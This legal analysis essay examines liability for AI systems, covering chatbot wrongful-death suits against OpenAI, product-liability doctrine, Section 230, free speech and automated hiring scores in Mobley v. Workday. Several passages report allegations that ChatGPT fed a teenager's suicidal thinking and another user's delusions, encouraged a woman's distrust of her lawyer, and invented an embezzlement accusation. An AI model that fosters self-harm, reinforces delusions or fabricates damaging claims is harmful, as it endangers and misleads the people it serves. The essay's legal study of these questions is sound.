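Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and become his "suicide coach" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Their claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI answered in November that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. It also pointed to chats in which he described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Even if a court decides that ChatGPT is a product, his parents will have to prove that it caused his death.

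In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with other California cases so that one court could manage all 12, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) calls them the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases." The name reflects the families' claims, and the order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. That was still the main open question in May, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains. The group is likely to grow, since the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco in October 2026.

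A related federal case has not answered the question either. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the case in favor of a state suit over the mother's death. He refused on April 13, 2026, because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling let the claims proceed in federal court without deciding whether they had merit.

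Victims of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI in Florida. One complaint, described by Claims Journal (2026), alleges that the gunman planned the attack with information from ChatGPT and that OpenAI designed a defective product and failed to warn the public. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits. It argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

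The facts of these cases support OpenAI's argument better than the facts of *Garcia* supported Character.AI's. Facts about when a building is busy are ordinary information, and a criminal, rather than the chatbot, directly harmed the victims. The plaintiffs' best answer under *Garcia* is that the chatbot was defective because it lacked a safeguard. They allege that it did not flag or escalate the conversations, which is a complaint about how the system was designed to respond when a user appears dangerous.

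### Claims that do not need a product

Some plaintiffs have made progress without settling whether the system is a product. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* reports that in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a social media case, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded $6 million, half of it punitive. This was a negligence verdict, although people often cite it as a victory for product liability. The judge overseeing the California cases had rejected the strict product liability claims in 2023.

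SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend product law to platform features, as it once modernized the law for mass-produced goods. A federal judge handling similar cases has already treated certain features as comparable to physical products. But the jury's verdict suggests the product label matters less than AI companies and their critics tend to assume, because a plaintiff with good evidence of what a company knew can win a design case without strict liability. The label matters more when the plaintiff has little evidence about the company's conduct.

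Consumer protection law gives state attorneys general another way around the problem. Eight of them relied mainly on it when they sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, each in a court of their own state. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, especially to parents. The attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. Florida filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims.

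The eight states' claims are only allegations so far. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

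A state that sues over deceptive safety claims can focus on what the company told the public and generally does not have to prove that the software is a product. This approach could extend fairly easily to automated decisions. If the clerk's vendor advertised its tool as free of age bias without checking, a state could sue over the advertisement. The clerk might not benefit, because the vendor made the promise to hospitals and any penalties would normally go to the state.

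### A risk score that was not a product

The appellate case closest to an automated decision about a person is *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), in which the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against the plaintiff. A man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial allegedly murdered Rodgers's son a few days later. New Jersey judges use the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Rodgers sued the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which was responsible for the formula, under New Jersey's product liability statute.

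The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Third Circuit agreed for two reasons. The foundation did not distribute the formula commercially, which Rodgers did not contest on appeal. The formula was also neither tangible property nor "remotely 'analogous to' it." The court explained that information, guidance and recommendations are not products, and that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious First Amendment concerns.

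Workday and similar vendors could not use the first reason, since they sell their software for money. The second is a real obstacle, because a résumé score is also an estimate that a formula produces, and it may reach the recruiter as a recommendation. The distinction in *Garcia* does not help the clerk much. Garcia could point to a missing age check, which was separate from anything the characters said, whereas the clerk claims that the information itself, her rating, was wrong.

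She would have a better argument if the software rejected her automatically. The score would then trigger the rejection email, much as a faulty sensor can trigger a machine, rather than advise anyone, and comparing it to guidance in a book would make little sense. The Third Circuit did not face this situation. The trial judge had found that the assessment "does not supplant judicial decision making but merely informs" it, according to *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019) from Arnold Ventures, the successor to the foundation that won the case. He had also held that Rodgers had not plausibly alleged that the formula caused the murder, but the appeals court did not reach that question.

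*Rodgers* is weaker authority than its frequent citation suggests. The four-page opinion is not precedential, and it predicts how New Jersey's highest court would read a New Jersey statute. The plaintiff also barely addressed the definition of a product. A better-argued case about a commercial tool could come out differently, even in the same court.

### Lost jobs and the economic loss rule

Even if a court treated the screening tool as a product, the clerk would face the economic loss rule, which keeps purely financial losses out of product liability. Strict liability compensates physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), a trucker lost business because his new truck bounced violently. The California Supreme Court reasoned that a maker should answer for the physical injuries its products cause, but that buyers and sellers can decide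 by contract how well a product must perform. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986).

If the tool injured the clerk's back and kept her off work, she could recover her lost wages as a consequence of the injury. Without a physical injury, the same wages are economic loss. An applicant who is denied a loan or an apartment also suffers only economic loss. The rule is a little unfair to all of them, because its usual justification is that people can protect themselves by contract, and the clerk never had a contract with the vendor.

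Suing for negligence might not solve this. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a gas leak emptied their neighborhood, and California's highest court held that they could not recover purely financial losses. The rule has an exception for people with a special relationship to the defendant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a contractor whose slow renovation of the premises had kept customers away. The clerk could argue that a tool for rating applicants is aimed at her far more directly than a gas well is at nearby shops. But the 2019 decision described the exception as protecting the intended beneficiaries of a transaction, and the hospital bought the tool for its own benefit.

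Discrimination statutes avoid this problem because they provide for lost pay, so product law may add little to an ordinary hiring case. It would be more useful where an automated decision leads to physical harm, for example if a flawed tool causes an insurer to stop paying for a patient's rehabilitation and he falls at home. The economic loss rule was not the obstacle to Rodgers's claim, which was about a death. The clerk's vendor does sell its tool commercially, but she has no physical injury.

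*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* shows how the rule could affect a business. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon Life in January 2024. She later uploaded her lawyer's letters to ChatGPT, which encouraged her distrust of him. She fired him, tried to reopen the case and filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate purpose, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. In March 2026, Nippon sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in federal court in Chicago. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists Nippon's claims as interference with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law.

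OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law, and that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026).

*Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon's case is a product liability case because ChatGPT lacks a design that would keep it from moving from legal information to legal advice. That is a plausible account of what went wrong, but probably bad advice for Nippon. The insurer's loss, the cost of answering pointless motions, is purely economic, so a product defect claim would invite the economic loss rule. *Architectural Negligence* goes further and says the setup is identical to that in the cases Meta lost. But the plaintiff in *K.G.M.*, one of those cases, was a young woman with a personal injury,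 not an insurer with a purely economic loss.

### The European directive and a bill in Congress

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lists software as a product. According to its explanatory recitals, this includes AI systems and software that customers use online by subscription, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. Information is not a product, so the contents of an e-book are not covered. Member states must have the rules in place by December 9, 2026, and the rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that date.

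Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

- A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the injury in question, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use.
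- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant can win a presumption of defect, causation or both by showing that they are likely.

The company can rebut each presumption, but the presumptions still give someone who cannot inspect a model much more help than American product law does.

The clerk could seldom use the directive. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, along with damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under one recital, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. If the rejection left her with diagnosed depression, that would count as damage, but she would still have to show that the tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. It is doubtful that an unfair rating is a safety defect.

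A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped a rejected job applicant more. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for fault-based claims, which are similar to negligence claims and need not involve physical injury. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and in some circumstances presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission said the proposal would make it easier to get compensation for harms such as discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A rejected applicant in Europe therefore has to rely mainly on equality law and the GDPR.

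In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. As introduced, the bill also counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it could give the clerk a product claim that the economic loss rule would otherwise bar. Congress has not passed it. Senators from both parties have since pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, but their main example was cyberattacks by rogue AI programs rather than decisions such as rejecting a job application.

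## The view that federal law shields the provider: Section 230 and free speech

A screening vendor that might otherwise be liable to the payroll clerk could argue that federal law bars her claim. It could rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally keeps online services from being liable for what other people post, or argue that the score it gave her is speech protected by the First Amendment. Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property, among others, but none for civil rights law, so a vendor that qualified for its protection could defeat a discrimination claim without defending its tool. Courts have applied the statute generously to websites that carry other people's posts, but much less so to companies that sell their own reports about people.

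### The three elements

Federal judges in California use a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), which Judge Jon Tigar restated in the Northern District of California's *Riganian v. LiveRamp Holdings, Inc*. Section 230(c)(1) protects a defendant if:

1. it provides or uses an "interactive computer service";
2. the plaintiff's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information; and
3. "another information content provider" supplied that information.

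Courts read the first element broadly, and a vendor whose customers use its software over the internet would almost certainly meet it. The second depends on the duty the plaintiff relies on. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let the plaintiffs sue Meta for breaking a promise to moderate other companies' advertisements, but held that Section 230 barred their negligence claim. A hospital could likewise sue a vendor that had promised to test its tool for age bias.

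Most of the litigation concerns the third element. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (U.S. Congress, 1996) defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. One advertisement can therefore have two providers, and a company that helped develop it can lose its protection even if a customer wrote the rest.

The defendant has to prove all three elements, so a plaintiff can usually defeat the defense early in a case by alleging facts that put one of them in dispute.

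### The case for immunity

The vendor's best textual argument is that Congress expected protected services to process content as well as carry it. The statute covers providers of software that can "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content" or "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it, which is a fair description of what a screening tool does to résumés.

The most helpful precedent is probably *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016). A locksmith blamed Yelp for a one-star review of his business, arguing in part that the star ratings were Yelp's own statements. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because Yelp had only combined its users' ratings into a single figure. The clerk's vendor could argue that it similarly reduces her résumé and the hospital's job posting to a label.

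A policy argument also supports immunity. A general tool works the same way for every customer, and its maker rarely knows what each one is doing with it. If the maker were liable for every unlawful use, it might withdraw the tool or severely restrict it, and lawful users would lose it too. Lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter apply this reasoning to software that writes advertisements, which follows instructions from swindlers and honest shopkeepers alike. If the vendor were immune, the clerk could still sue the hospital, which would remain liable for its own hiring decision.

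The textual argument is weaker than it looks because the list of software functions only helps a vendor show the first element, that it belongs to the class of companies that can claim protection. The vendor must still show that somebody else supplied the information. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this problem at the Supreme Court's argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, when he suggested that a program that writes poetry goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

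### Material contribution, from roommates to data dossiers

The main test for the third element comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, asked what they wanted in a roommate, and used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the required questions or the search system built on them. The court held that the statute did protect an open comments box, even though some users wrote discriminatory demands there, because the website had not asked for them.

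Under this rule, a service loses its protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content. It does not lose protection merely by supplying a neutral tool that customers can use lawfully or unlawfully. The website still won, because the court held in 2012 that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of a roommate.

A California appeals court took the rule further in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023). Samantha Liapes alleged that she missed insurance advertisements because Facebook let insurers choose their audience by age and sex, and because its own algorithm sorted people the same way. Facebook argued that its tools were neutral, but the court disagreed at the pleading stage because Facebook had collected everyone's age and sex and built the system that used them. The advertisements themselves were presumably lawful, and the alleged violation was in how they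 were distributed. That makes *Liapes* the closest of these cases to résumé screening. But it is not a general ban on targeting by protected characteristics. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* describes a federal judge's refusal in 2026 to read it as one.

*Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022) involved a company that sold background checks to employers, lenders and insurers. Three Virginia men said they lost jobs or housing because of errors in its reports, Courthouse News reported. The trial judge ruled for the company because it had bought the underlying records from government agencies and other businesses. The Fourth Circuit reversed on all four claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to Justia's *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P* (2022). Two of the claims did not treat the company as a publisher.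 The other two concerned accuracy, and for those the company was a content provider because it had allegedly replaced parts of the records with its own summaries and left out information.

*Henderson* was the first appeals court decision on whether Section 230 bars credit-reporting claims. Goldman, who generally favors broad immunity, called the opinion "terrible" in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230* (2022) and argued that it undercuts *Zeran*, the 1997 decision that most later immunity rulings rely on.

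Judge Tigar went further in the LiveRamp case in July 2025. The plaintiffs allege that LiveRamp, a data broker, combines browsing records, addresses and other data into profiles of about 700 million people, and that customers can buy lists of, for example, union members or people with cancer. Judge Tigar held that LiveRamp was the content provider of those profiles because it generated them, even though much of the raw data came from others. The plaintiffs did not have to allege that LiveRamp had distorted the data. The advocacy group Public Knowledge makes the same argument in *Data Brokers, and Other Things Not Covered by 230*, which calls a dossier "a new information product." The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so LiveRamp can still contest the facts.

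Not every court would go that far. In *Foley v. IRBsearch* (2025), a federal judge in New York considered a background report that listed public records under headings such as "Bankruptcy Records." The judge treated the list as other people's information rather than a new product, and held that Section 230 barred the defamation claim. The credit-reporting claims survived because they concerned the company's own duties. Goldman (2025), in *Section 230 Applies to Consumer Reporting Agencies (But Only Sometimes)*, objects that a claim about accuracy is a "backdoor defamation claim" and should also have failed.

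### Two rulings about Meta's advertising tools

On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg, who is also presiding over *Lyons v. OpenAI*, decided two cases about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In both, scammers ran advertisements that seemed to come from respected finance professionals, drew people into WhatsApp groups and promoted a Chinese penny stock, which then collapsed. Section 230 did not block the suit by investors in *Bouck v. Meta*, who say they lost more than $300 million, but it did block most of the claims in *Suddeth v. Meta*, which came from financial professionals whom the scammers had impersonated.

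The two complaints described different things that Meta's software had done. The investors in *Bouck* alleged that the scammers used a Meta tool called Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to write text and alter images. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces the judge's example. A Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns," and it added lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The judge accepted that the tool would not have written this without a prompt, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." If the investors' allegations were true, Meta had supplied some of the false statements.

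In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2026), the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had shown scammers' advertisements to the people most likely to respond. Judge Seeborg held that the algorithms had helped distribute the ads, but that the scammers had written every false word and Meta's tools were "content neutral on their own." He dismissed the complaint but let the plaintiffs file a new one.

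Baran and colleagues object that a generative tool is just as neutral, because it treats honest and dishonest prompts alike. But equal treatment of customers does not determine who wrote the sentence. Their stronger criticism is that the judge could have held that Meta contributed to the advertisements without calling the language Meta's creation. The difference matters because a creator may be directly liable under some laws without knowing of the fraud, while someone who merely assists usually has to know of it to be liable.

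Judge Seeborg was also unpersuaded by Meta's argument that it did not know what the advertisements contained because software had reviewed them. He reasoned that Meta had chosen to use software for the job, so it could not plead ignorance. Goldman thinks the judge gave too little attention to the question of when a company knows what its software has processed. If other courts follow the judge's reasoning, a screening vendor will find it harder to claim that it did not know its tool's results.

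On June 11, however, Judge Seeborg of the Northern District of California dismissed the investors' case in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). He relied on a federal statute that bars large state-law class actions over misstatements connected with securities trades. The investors had avoided Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped write the advertisements, but that allegation also brought their case under the securities statute. The dismissal was without prejudice and did not disturb the March reasoning, which no appeals court has reviewed. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same securities ground, and the investors in those cases have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

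### When a recommendation is the platform's own speech

The Third Circuit would probably not accept the distinction between writing and recommending. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting a choking "challenge" from a video that another user made and TikTok's algorithm put in her feed. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims over the recommendation. The Supreme Court had just reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in its own expression when it curates a feed. The Third Circuit concluded that a recommendation must then be the platform's own speech rather than someone else's.

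*Anderson* binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but elsewhere it is a minority view. The Fourth Circuit held in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) that Section 230 protected Facebook's algorithmic recommendations, even though it had earlier decided *Henderson*. But the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* (2026) describes concurring opinions in *Doe v. Meta* in which judges argued for less protection for algorithmic recommendations, though the ruling followed existing law.

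### Who wrote the score

Suppose the hospital's recruiter opens the list of 300 applicants and finds the payroll clerk ranked 212th and labeled "low." The clerk wrote the résumé and the hospital wrote the job posting, but the vendor's software produced the ranking and the label.

If the clerk's résumé falsely accused her last employer of fraud, and the employer sued the vendor for passing on the accusation, Section 230 should protect the vendor. But the clerk is objecting to the label, which neither she nor the hospital wrote. *Kimzey* does not help the vendor much, because Yelp averaged ratings that its users had given, whereas nobody had rated the clerk until the software did.

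If the ranking unlawfully disadvantages older people, all of the illegality lies in the ranking, because the clerk's résumé contains nothing harmful for an algorithm to spread. A vendor could still cite *Suddeth* and argue that it only orders résumés, as a social network orders posts, which might sound plausible if the tool displayed no label. But in *Suddeth* the algorithm spread scammers' lies, and those lies did the damage. *Liapes* supports the clerk on this point even in a court that rejects *Anderson*.

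The vendor has a stronger claim to Section 230 protection when the hospital makes the choices. If the software offers a blank field for rules and the hospital types in an age cutoff, the field resembles the open comments box in *Roommates.com*. If the vendor's setup screen required every employer to pick an age range, it would resemble the questions that lost protection in that case. So Section 230 would tend to protect the vendors that need it least, because they are already protected under Judge Lin's spreadsheet example in *Mobley*.

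The second element is also a problem for the vendor, because the duty not to discriminate in hiring has little to do with publishing. A human recruiter who phoned the hospital and advised against hiring the clerk because of her age would break the same law, and a claim against the recruiter would not be about publication.

### Whether vendors have raised the defense

Sellers of background checks have raised Section 230 as a defense, with mixed results in *Henderson* and *Foley*. No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a company that scores job applicants, tenants or insurance claims.

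Published accounts of the leading cases describe defenses other than Section 230. Fortune (2024) reported that SafeRent, which scored rental applicants, argued that landlords made the final decision, and The Markup (2020) reported that CoreLogic's defenses included a similar argument. Eightfold reportedly argues that its software analyzes what applicants themselves provide. This comes close to a Section 230 defense, but the company uses it to contest claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In the best-known insurance case, over software that predicted how long patients would need care, UnitedHealth relied mainly on the Medicare statute. Any of these companies may have listed Section 230 among its defenses without pursuing it.

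Vendors have reason to be reluctant to claim immunity. A vendor would have to argue that its score is someone else's information, while its sales staff tell employers that the score contains insight they could not get elsewhere. A judge who rejected the argument might also write that the vendor created the score, and plaintiffs could then quote that statement on other issues.

The Section 230 defense has also become less useful for ending cases early. In August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed Meta's immediate appeals from rulings denying it Section 230 protection, in an opinion by Judge Nguyen (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). A defendant in that circuit that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case will usually have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court considers it.

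### Scores and chatbot output as speech

A company that loses Section 230 protection because the output, such as a score, is its own statement may argue that the First Amendment therefore limits how far the government can punish it for that output. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes this trade-off for social media but reports that a federal judge's order of August 5, 2026, which refused to block a California law on addictive feeds, casts doubt on it. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in the Congressional Research Service overview *Section 230*, also expect First Amendment protection to be narrower than the statute's.

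In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive its characters' output. Judge Conway let the company assert that right for its users but left open at that stage whether the output was speech. She asked what made a language model's words expressive, and drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, which questioned whether a platform expresses anything when it leaves a judgment to AI.

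Her hesitation is open to criticism. The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, and a reader can learn from a paragraph whoever or whatever wrote it. If chatbot output were not speech, a state could presumably forbid chatbots to criticize the governor. A court can treat the output as speech and still allow a case like *Garcia* to proceed, because people can sue over some kinds of speech, such as fraud and defamation.

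A screening vendor would do better to cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated creating and disseminating information as speech and struck down Vermont's limits on the sale and use of data about doctors' prescriptions. The vendor could also cite *Rodgers*, in which the Third Circuit was concerned that strict liability for a risk formula could burden the distribution of ideas.

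But several older decisions weigh against using that principle to immunize a hiring score. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting company had wrongly told five subscribers that a contractor was bankrupt. The Supreme Court allowed damages under a standard that protects speakers less than the one it applies to speech on public issues, and the lead opinion stressed that the report served only the company and its paying customers. The clerk's score has an even smaller audience. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Court upheld an order against a newspaper that sorted help-wanted advertisements into columns by sex. The newspaper called this editorial judgment, but the Court reasoned that the columns assisted illegal discrimination in hiring.

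On these authorities, the free speech defense looks weak against a claim that a tool unlawfully screens out older applicants, but stronger against a law that dictates what a vendor may write or forbids it to publish accurate information. Mealey's *Data-Aggregator Can’t Dismiss Putative Class UCL And Privacy Claims, Judge Rules* (2022) reports that a federal judge in California refused to dismiss privacy claims against a website that compiled personal information, although the website had raised a broader defense under both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

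### Defendants can win without immunity

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the chatbot invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Walters sued for defamation. Section 230 was an unpromising defense because nobody else had supplied the false statement, but OpenAI won without it. In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge granted summary judgment for three reasons. The journalist could not reasonably have taken the statement as fact, because he had seen the chatbot's warnings about errors and soon found that the story was false. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone at fault under the higher standard for public figures. He had also suffered no damages.

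The same could happen to the clerk. Even if a judge ruled that the vendor created her score, she would have to prove that the tool disadvantages older people and that some statute makes the vendor liable for it. But she would have a better answer to the warnings, because the hospital buys the score so that its recruiter does not have to read every file, whereas ChatGPT's users can check a surprising claim before they repeat it.

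### Bills to change Section 230

In the summer of 2026, courts were still applying Section 230 without an exception for AI. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the protection from claims involving generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress. It defined generative AI by its ability to produce new text, images and other media, so a vendor whose tool only ranks people could have argued that the bill did not apply.

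The SAFE TECH Act would do more for someone like the clerk because it would exempt civil rights claims, regardless of the technology involved. Senators Mark Warner, Mazie Hirono and Amy Klobuchar announced the bill in February 2021 (Hans, 2021, *Revisiting Roommates.com*), but it has not passed. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed repealing all of Section 230 after a two-year delay. Repeal would matter a great deal to job boards, which carry postings that employers write, and probably much less to a vendor that produces its own scores.

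## Who decides when a person can override the score

Vendors say a recruiter at the hospital turned the payroll clerk down, while plaintiffs like Derek Mobley say recruiters go along with the software. A vendor's comparison of itself to a spreadsheet maker looks fair if the employer makes every decision itself and so has delegated nothing, but much less fair if recruiters hardly ever depart from the score. European law raises the same issue, since the SCHUFA ruling applies only where a lender draws strongly on the score. The consumer-reporting claims against Eightfold depend much less on whether recruiters follow the score, because a company can sell a report on someone even if the buyer ignores it.

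### What Workday's software tells the employer

*Mobley* centers on Candidate Skills Match, Workday's résumé-matching tool, which rates applicants from "strong" to "low." The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it hard to reconcile the company's own description of the feature with its denial that it recommends or screens out anyone. The court was right, because a measure of how well someone's skills fit a job is an assessment of that person, whatever the employer does with it.

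Some of the other evidence the court cited is weaker. A Workday web page advertised AI-driven "job recommendations" that would expand an employer's pool of candidates, but this could mean suggesting jobs to people as easily as suggesting people to employers.

Workday says its AI cannot reject anyone without the employer's participation, but that participation could take two forms. A recruiter might see the clerk's "low" rating, open her file and click "reject." Or someone at the hospital might have written a rule a year earlier that rejects everyone rated "low," and nobody has looked at a low-rated file since. Workday says customers can write rules that reject applicants based on their answers, but Judge Rita Lin has not decided whether a rule can also act on an AI rating. If it can, the employer participates by writing the rule, but the ratings from Workday's algorithm still determine who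 is rejected.

The judge did not need to resolve this in May 2025, because the plaintiffs' theory covers taking part in a decision as well as automatic rejection. She also reasoned that the weight each employer gave to the ratings did not matter at that stage, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal footing. To seek an order stopping the practice, applicants over 40 would have to show that the tool put them at a disadvantage and that they intend to apply through Workday again, but not that they would otherwise have got the job. Their qualifications could still matter if they want damages, and the judge suggested that a trial could decide liability for the whole group first and leave individual payments for later.

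On this reasoning, the power to override a score matters less than vendors suggest. An applicant ranked near the bottom of a list of 300 is worse off than one near the top, even if the recruiter can scroll down. But Judge Lin left open who counts as disadvantaged, and told the two sides to work out whether applicants rated "fair" or "good" could qualify as well as those rated "low".

### The motion to break up the collective

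On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to let them represent classes of applicants on their discrimination claims. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that they cited rejections within hours of an application. They also cited a Workday witness who said there were more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024. With about one offer for every 13 applications, most applications through the platform would fail no matter who or what made the decisions, so the number of rejections is poor evidence that software made them.

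In its November 10 motion to decertify the age collective, Workday also disputes who belongs in it. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened applications from the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 members. The procedure for joining called for an outside administrator to check each person's list of employers against a list of customers that had used the AI features, but an employer on both lists may not have used those features on every applicant. The hospital, for example, might have turned on Candidate Skills Match in 2023, a year after the clerk applied.

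Workday also notes that, of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, which is presumably what Workday wants the judge to infer. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their accounts would consist mostly of rejection and silence even if the software had a large effect. A useful comparison would show how often similar applicants advanced with the feature on and with it off.

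Workday's better argument is that a court would have to go job by job, because each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. Judge Lin could set such points aside in 2025, but now she has to look at the evidence. If she breaks up the collective after the March 2027 hearing, its members can no longer pursue their age claims together, but that ruling would not establish that the employers made the decisions.

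### Chang's decisional-weight test

Chang proposes distinguishing vendors that supply a tool from those that make hiring decisions by how much "decisional weight" their software carries. No court has adopted the test. Under it, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before anyone at the employer sees their files, but not if it only supplies a database of candidates without scoring or filtering them. Chang considers Workday an agent, treating it as fact that its software rejects applicants automatically, although Workday disputes this.

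Products that make recommendations fall in between, and for those Chang would look at how recruiters respond. If recruiters can reject a recommendation but almost never do, it carries as much weight as an automatic rejection. If they treat it as one consideration among several, the vendor is not an agent.

Suppose two employers buy the same tool, and it rates 1,000 applicants "low" at each company. The first employer opens 30 of those files and advances 3 people. The second opens all 1,000 and advances 200.

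At the first employer, 970 people lost their chance without anyone reading their applications, and only 0.3% of the low-rated group advanced. The recruiter could have opened the other files, but it is hard to say that she made a decision about the people in them. She advanced 10% of the 30 people whose files she did open. If she picked those files at random, she would have advanced roughly another 97 people by reading the rest. Under Chang's test, the vendor is probably this employer's agent. It is probably not the second employer's agent, because people rated "low" there still had a one in five chance of advancing.

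There are good reasons for a court to look beyond those figures. The first employer may have had two openings and fifty strong applicants, and stopped reading when it had enough. It would then have left most files unopened under any system. The tool would still have had a great deal of influence, because it determined whose files went unopened, but it would not have determined how many.

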